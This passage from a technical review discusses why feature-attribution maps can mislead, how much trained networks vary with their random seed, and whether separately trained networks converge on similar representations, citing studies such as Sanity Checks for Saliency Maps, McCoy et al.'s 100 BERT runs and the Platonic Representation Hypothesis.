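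The methods can also give different results when the baseline is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that is 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers acknowledge that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

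Computing Shapley values requires a rule for what the model would output if some features were missing, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different rules give very different scores. Lundberg and Lee's rule is to average the output over examples that share the remaining feature values. Suppose $(x, y)$ is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and very occasionally (5, 5), and the model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Its average output is about 2.5, and its output for (5, 5) is 25. Knowing that either feature is 5 raises the expected output to 25, because $x$ is 5 only when $y$ is 5. Each feature therefore gets half of the difference, about 11.25, even though the model never uses $x$.

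This is a serious problem when looking for spurious cues, because they are by definition correlated with the right answer. Even if a network ignored a hospital's label on an X-ray, a map could still attribute its prediction to the label. Many practical versions avoid this error by treating the features as independent, but then the network processes combinations of features that may never occur in reality.

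### Maps from networks with scrambled weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They used a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothes.

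Plain gradient maps changed when layers were made random, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer that still has the layout of an image. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

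The results for integrated gradients were mixed. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the slopes by the input itself (when the baseline is black), so the picture stays visible even if the slopes are noise.

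In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, and a person might well have accepted the map as an explanation. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which involves no network, produces very similar pictures.

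Critics of interpretability sometimes overgeneralize from this kind of result. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers to random values, and conclude that the maps do not capture what a model has learned. That criticism is fair for guided backpropagation, but gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps did change.

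Whether a method fails the weight test depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, because its maps for trained networks picked out the relevant object and differed from its maps for a random network. When an image contains only one object, any method that traces edges will highlight the relevant object. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong cue.

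### A limit on what scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, we cannot safely infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that the feature makes no difference. People often read the scores in these ways.

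Suppose a model has a single feature, which is 5 in the example of interest and 0 in the baseline. The output is 10 when the feature is 5 and 7 when it is 0. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 3, whether the output is rising, falling or flat near 5. If the output at 0 were 10 instead, the score would be 0, even if the model behaved exactly the same near 5.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that are complete and also *linear*, which here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. There are two assumptions:

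1. The feature can vary over some range around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

Under these assumptions, for any two ways the output might depend on the feature near the example, no procedure that uses only the scores can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than guessing.

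This is a worst-case result. It allows for the possibility that the networks training actually produces are better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of images, with ten networks for each. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh, however, because each feature was a single pixel, and a label on an X-ray covers a great many. (The theorem does extend to groups of features.)

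Attribution methods are still reliable in some cases. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their letters. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, the test would give no false alarms and catch over 90 per cent of real cases. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so you need a fairly specific suspicion first.

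*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Suppose that two features nearly always occur together, and that two equally good models rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put a different feature first each time, so it isn't stable. Only declaring a tie avoids this, and then the ranking isn't complete. The same problem arises with spurious cues, because they are correlated with real ones in this way.

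Attribution can fail even when researchers know exactly what information a task requires. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used tasks built from logical rules such as AND and OR. Every saliency method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in some cases. This could happen because, if the rule is "A or B" and both are true, removing either one alone doesn't change the result.

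### The source tag on the horses

Researchers have nevertheless used attribution to find spurious cues that nobody was looking for. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two very accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each unit contributed.

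For some horse pictures, one classifier's attribution map was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small text tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently no one had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the classifier's "horse" answer became much weaker, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse".

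The classifier that used the tag was an older type of model, not a neural network. It was based on Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small image patches. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected the network's output.

But the neural network used a bad cue of its own. Lapuschkin and colleagues found nothing wrong when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. They then had a program group the maps by similar patterns, and one group of aeroplane pictures stood out because its maps were bright along the borders. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

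In both cases a map raised the suspicion and an edit to the image confirmed it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which covers similar methods for medical images, notes that after maps are sorted into groups, a person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a spurious cue or a valid one. Most studies don't sort their maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that they usually examine maps one image at a time, without a statistical test over the whole dataset, and proposes such a test.

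### Can people find a cue they don't suspect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They trained some networks to depend on a cue, confirmed that adding it to other images changed their answers, and compared these defective networks with sound ones.

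When an image contained the tag, both the defective and the sound networks' maps highlighted it. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, defective networks averaged 0.71 and sound ones 0.76. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

They also compared maps for images without any cue, which an engineer who suspects nothing is likely to look at. They conclude that these maps give no sign of the problem, but the numbers are less clear. For three of the four methods, maps from sound and defective networks were only weakly similar by the study's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. An engineer with one network and no sound copy to compare it with would still struggle to use that difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues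 that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

The most practical evidence is from 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of them saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Others saw how strongly the network responded to named concepts, or which training images had influenced it most, and a control group saw only its answers. The median ratings were:

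| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warned about cues | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warned about cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The maps helped somewhat, lowering the defective network's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But people who saw maps did not rate it any lower even after a warning. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts, which could include the cue itself, rejected the network.

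An attribution map can't show a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the training pictures of sheep contained an artificial patch, and the network learned to recognise sheep by it. The network then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one of these mistakes could not show that the missing patch was the reason. Tracing the mistake back to the most influential training images revealed this, because those images showed sheep with the patch.

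### Attribution in language models

With language models, the features are usually words or sentences of the prompt, and researchers typically check an attribution by deleting some of them and seeing whether the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. Some delete the highest-scoring features and look for a large change in the output, while others keep only those features and look for little change.

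Tests that check an attribution method by removing text can be misleading. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a method can score better simply because the test left more of the text in place. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that attribution had credited and found a limit to how much the output got worse, whichever method chose the sentences, because the models could write something plausible from memory.

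Text with words removed is also unlike what the model saw in training, so a change in the output may only show that the model handles strange text badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for calling an attribution faithful. Its scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have prepared it for such changes. Most existing models would need different training to meet the second condition.

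A language model generates one word at a time, and each word depends on the prompt and the words already generated. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these dependencies back through the intermediate words. This method did better than scoring each output word directly in all 40 deletion-style tests on two sets of questions. The average improvement was 11 per cent overall and 16 per cent in mathematics.

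A harder test is whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing the model's internal activity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The researchers then changed each feature's strength. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated weakly with the size of the effect (about 0.26) but not with its direction (−0.05 when the scores came from a linear classifier). The classifier's own weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

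One possible reason is in Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. The score's sign therefore depends on whether the feature is above or below average in a given example, and over many examples the positive and negative scores cancel out.

### Identical scores, different insides

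All these methods concern how an output depends on an input. Perfect attribution would identify every cue a network uses, which would help to settle whether those cues are accidental, but not whether the network is disorganised inside.

Integrated gradients is designed so that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently they are built. Sundararajan and colleagues call this *implementation invariance*, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without it the scores might reflect things like the network's architecture. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to give credit to pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates it, so its scores can change with how the network is built, but it still produces only one number per pixel. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*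 (2025) calls the general problem underspecification, because several explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well.

Suppose one network multiplies two numbers by a short procedure and another does it through thousands of separate special cases, but their outputs agree everywhere. For an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores, 1/2 for each number.

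## How much does a trained network depend on its random seed?

Attribution is applied to one trained network, so it can't show whether a second training run on the same data would produce a similar one. Networks that differ only in their random seed usually get almost the same score on ordinary held-out data, but they can behave very differently on new kinds of data.

### A hundred versions of BERT

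One of the clearest demonstrations used BERT, a language model from Google. Developers usually adapt such a model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, that is, continuing to train it on examples of that task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same BERT weights, and the seed affected only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of it.

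All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on 9,815 held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, which also supplied the training data. They also agreed on most individual pairs, with all 100 getting the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentence pairs for which shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, with an average of 19 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

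Most of the networks relied on the shortcut, and even the best did only modestly better than chance. Results on passive sentences hardly varied. All 100 networks almost always inferred wrongly from sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers, and none scored above 4 per cent. The seed therefore affected only how often a network avoided the shortcut, not whether training produced it.

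*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that divided the 100 networks into two groups, one that made some use of syntax and one that treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The groups lay in separate low-loss regions, so there seem to be at least two distinct solutions with the same MNLI score.

### Underspecification

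D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training is usually *underspecified*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy $x + y = 10$. If those networks behave differently on other data, arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which behaviour the developer gets.

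This differs from the usual account of spurious cues. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a network that uses the ink will score better on held-out photographs than one that ignores it, so every well-trained network should have the same fault. In the underspecified case, a network without the fault would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

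To see how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs and on damaged versions of the same photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

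| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged ones, and a copy's score on undamaged images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. More natural changes also increased the differences between copies. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs, but about 51 per cent of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in varied settings and positions.

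D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a network for detecting diabetic eye disease. The scores of ten copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers found that this was probably not due to the smaller number of photographs from that camera (287, compared with 3,712 in the standard set), although scores vary more by chance on a small test set.

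### How much of the variation is noise?

Chance matters in large test sets too. Suppose a network has probability $p$ of classifying a new image correctly. Its score on $n$ images then varies from one test set to another with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 94 per cent and 10,000 images, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

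or about 0.24 percentage points. One and the same network could easily score 93.8 per cent on one test set and 94.2 per cent on another.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, varying the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, but some seeds gave more than 95. Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, these networks beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points. Their advantage on the first half was therefore almost all luck with those particular images, and choosing the best of thousands of seeds would hardly have improved the classifier.

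The scores on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, well below 0.24. The formula overestimates the variation between runs because it treats all images as equally hard, when in fact some are easy for every network and some are hard for every network. For example, suppose every network gets 9,000 of the images right, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting any one of the other 1,000 wrong. The average accuracy is still 94 per cent, but the standard deviation is now

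$$\frac{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0015$$

or 0.15 points. Jordan did this calculation with the measured error rate of every image and got 0.145, which accounts for nearly all the observed variation. By Jordan's estimate, the true accuracy of the networks, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

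Noise can also explain the small differences between the BERT networks on MNLI. For a score of 84 per cent on 9,815 pairs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so a range of 1.2 points among 100 networks is unremarkable. But noise is far too small to explain the range from 0 to 66 per cent on the swapped sentences. It also doesn't explain the spread on the pixelated photographs, where the standard deviation was 2.4 points. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 19.7 per cent, noise alone would give about 0.18 points.

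The formula only describes how much a score varies between samples of the same kind of data, so it doesn't limit how differently two networks can behave on another kind. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Unstable training is another exception. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small task, the same estimate was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

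### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If some seeds do give better networks, perhaps the starting weights make the difference. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed the best-known version of this idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, where they wanted to explain a practical puzzle. Engineers can often delete more than 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. Yet if they give the remaining connections new random weights and train again, the small network usually learns badly.

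Frankle and Carbin's experiment has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. *Prune* it by deleting the weights closest to zero, for example the smallest 20 per cent.
4. *Rewind* it by setting each remaining weight back to its saved starting value.
5. Retrain the smaller network, then prune and rewind again to shrink it further.

Seven rounds of pruning leave about 21 per cent of the weights. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, the remaining part learned faster than the full network and reached a slightly higher accuracy. It could be pruned to about 3 per cent of the original size before its accuracy fell below the full network's. Frankle and Carbin call such a part a *winning ticket*.

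They then kept the winning ticket's connections but gave them new random starting weights. With 21 per cent of the weights left, the network took 2.5 times as long to learn as it had with its original starting weights, and was half a percentage point less accurate. The ticket's success therefore depended partly on those original weights. The connections matter too. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that either new weights or shuffled connections made tickets worse in networks that learn a range of plausible values for each weight.

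Frankle and Carbin consistently found winning tickets, whichever random weights they started from. The digit network has 266,000 weights, and each subset of them is a possible ticket, so the network contains $2^{266{,}000}$ tickets. With that many, it needs no special luck to contain a winner. The experiment shows that a *small* network depends heavily on its starting weights, but it doesn't show this for a large one. Frankle and Carbin also suggest that training a large network works by finding and training a well-initialised part of it, but they present this as an untested conjecture.

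Later research has made the starting weights look less special:

- *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) found that in larger networks, rewinding to the start wasn't enough. The researchers had to rewind to a point early in training, so the first stretch of training had already helped to make the ticket.
- *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) offers a reason why a ticket's connections don't work with new starting weights. The units in a layer have no natural order, and two networks can do the same thing with different units. A pattern of connections that fits one network may therefore need reordering before it fits another.
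- *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studied language models that had already learned from a large amount of text and then received further training with rewards for correct answers. Training a random subset of the weights was enough, as long as the subset wasn't too small.

Some tickets work without any training of their weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites a case in which part of a large network with random weights matched the accuracy of a smaller, trained network on ImageNet. That part had to be chosen from an enormous number of others, and choosing which connections to keep is itself a way of fitting a network to a task, so the result doesn't come from luck alone.

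### Repeated runs of language models

Training a large language model many times is expensive, so most studies of how seeds affect language models use small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size nearly always reached similar accuracy and went through the same stages of training at about the same time. The two exceptions were 410-million-parameter models whose loss rose suddenly during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the kinds of text that contributed most at each stage were also broadly the same across seeds, except in one of those two failed runs.

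But models with the same accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The models ended up at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as it would be for random answers to four-option questions, a value of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

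In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used some of the same models to compare the probabilities that different runs assigned to each possible next word. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use the context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ones hardly did.

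By the end of training, the runs' predictions agreed well for common words and function words such as "the" and "of", and less well for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions for rare words differed more than before training, when every model gave all words roughly equal probability. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier could also distinguish between texts written by models that differed only in their starting weights or the order of their training data.

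Neither the starting weights nor the data order seems to be the main source of variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the weights and the order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone appears to produce almost the full variation. Jordan also reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can make two image classifiers disagree as much as two different seeds would, although this depended on how long they trained. It is therefore hard to call any particular starting weights lucky, since such a small change to them can lead to a different result.

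Some benchmarks are less stable than the ones in PolyPythias. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the data order was fixed. Such variation can make a useless training method look good. For example, some researchers train models on an artificial language, such as strings of nested brackets, before ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated this three times with 154-million-parameter models, and some identical set-ups helped in one run and did harm in another. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), however, a version of the method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model, and within each category of practical task its effect had the same direction for all three seeds.

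### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and it appears abruptly once models reach a certain size. Some think models only become capable of learning the ability at that size. Others blame all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide gradual progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose instead that size gradually changes the probability that a training run will learn the ability.

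Suppose that 30 per cent of training runs succeed at one model size and 70 per cent at a larger one. Someone who trains a single model of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. That would look like a sudden breakthrough, although the probability of success may have risen smoothly with size.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the successful group grew gradually with size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. The first explanation is partly right, because no model below a certain size succeeded, but that size was well below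 the one at which most runs succeeded.

They got a similar result with a real language model that has 500 million parameters. They made 80 copies, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and retrained them on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10 per cent of the training data came from the exam, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored 25 per cent or more. The ordinary training loss showed no such split. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

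Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced such jumps to a fairly specific change inside the models, which happened at a random point in training. They tested the PolyPythias models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded, but at different times. In each case, the ability arrived when parts of the model called attention heads learned which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model from just before the jump, that version recovered most of the missing performance.

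### What repeats from run to run

A developer whose network does well on data like its training data, such as held-out photographs, can expect about the same score from another random seed, so in that sense the network's success isn't luck. The order in which a network learns things and the mistakes that come from a shortcut in its training data are also mostly the same across seeds.

The seed has much more influence on answers to uncertain questions, on abilities only just within a model's reach, and on how a network handles new kinds of input. The addition and exam experiments show that making models larger reduces the seed's influence on abilities only just within reach. It's less clear that larger models depend less on the seed when handling new kinds of input, since BiT's copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast.

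A model's loss does little to predict such differences. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes 278 small language models trained on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final losses were all within 5 per cent of each other. Each model was then fine-tuned to work out angles between lines that connect cities. Each training example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two. Accuracy on the test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the 27 models with the lowest losses, only two were among the 15 that did well, about as many as a random choice of 27 models would include.

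A good model's success depended on the combination of its starting weights and data order, and neither gave reliably good results in other combinations. But what the good models had learned could be transferred. Yang and Park trained two poorly performing models to imitate one of the best. Their accuracy stayed at about 7 per cent when they imitated its outputs, but rose to 28 and 27 per cent when they imitated its internal activity both before and during fine-tuning.

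## Do separately trained networks form similar representations?

Two networks may have learned mostly the same features even if they answer hard questions differently. Shared features would be the strongest argument against luck, because a feature that one training run picked up by accident should not keep appearing in others. Real networks resemble each other much more than Wolfram's mutated systems did, but researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is and what causes it.

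### Matching units one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an early ImageNet classifier from different random starting weights. The copies' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to a large set of held-out photographs, then matched each unit in one network to the unit in another whose responses correlated best with its own.

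In the first layer, many units had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation close to 1. For others, the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. Matches were worse in later layers, and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks share a core of features, but that some rarer features appear in some networks and not others.

Two networks can learn the same things even if a unit in one has no partner in the other. One network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces and another might use five, which would leave one unit unmatched even if both networks could distinguish the same faces. The researchers found small groups of units that covered the same range of patterns in different networks but divided it differently. For this reason, many later studies compare whole representations instead of single units.

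### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much bolder claim that networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when their designs and goals differ, and even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the photographs and sentences are the shadows, and training on enough of them is supposed to recover the reality that produced them.

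"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained networks to form similar representations. First, each task a representation has to serve adds constraints, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, so two large networks should end up more alike than two small ones. Third, training tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from using their spare capacity on needlessly complicated ones.

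They also prove convergence for a simplified world. Suppose a network learns to give two things similar representations when they tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity between $a$ and $b$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. If knives and forks each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and both appear in 5 per cent, this comes to $\log(0.05/0.01) = \log 5 \approx 1.6$. A network would get the same figure from photographs of the scenes as from sentences about them, provided that neither medium loses any information.

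Real photographs and sentences do lose information. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech, an example a reviewer gave the researchers. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information two media share may limit how far their representations can converge.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can test the hypothesis by comparing which inputs have similar representations in each network. They cannot compare the representations number by number, because one network may represent an input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no special connection to the tenth in the other.

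Huh and colleagues compare representations using *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. They run photographs through a vision model and their captions through a language model. For each photograph-caption pair, they list the $k$ other pairs with the closest representations in each model, then calculate the fraction of entries the two lists share.

Suppose that $k = 3$ and the item is a beagle. The vision model's nearest neighbours are a spaniel, a fox and a brown teddy bear, while the language model's are a spaniel, a dog show and a greyhound race. Only the spaniel is on both lists, so the beagle scores 1/3. If the lists for a lighthouse have two items in common, it scores 2/3, and the average for the two items is 1/2. For a whole collection of $n$ items,

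$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in model $A$.

If the two models' representations were unrelated, any item on one list would have a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on the other. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 items, the overlap expected by chance is therefore $10/999$, or about 1 per cent.

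Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of the 10 neighbours were the same, whereas about 0.1 of the 10 would match by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

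Researchers use *stitching* to test whether one network can work with another's representation, which shared neighbours don't show. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trained adapter. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who stitched together a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on photographs of places. The combination still worked well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

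### Correcting for chance

Some other similarity measures give high scores even to unrelated models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, which it calls width and depth.

Width matters for measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities at once. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar every pair of inputs is. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after centring, then

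$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

which is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. But random lists of several thousand numbers are nearly all perpendicular to one another. In a table made from such lists, each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else, so two of these tables match well even though both are random. Wider networks, which have longer lists, therefore get higher scores. Neighbour overlap has hardly any of this problem, because the length of the lists does not affect its chance level.

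Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs between them, and the highest of 768 scores can look impressive by chance alone.

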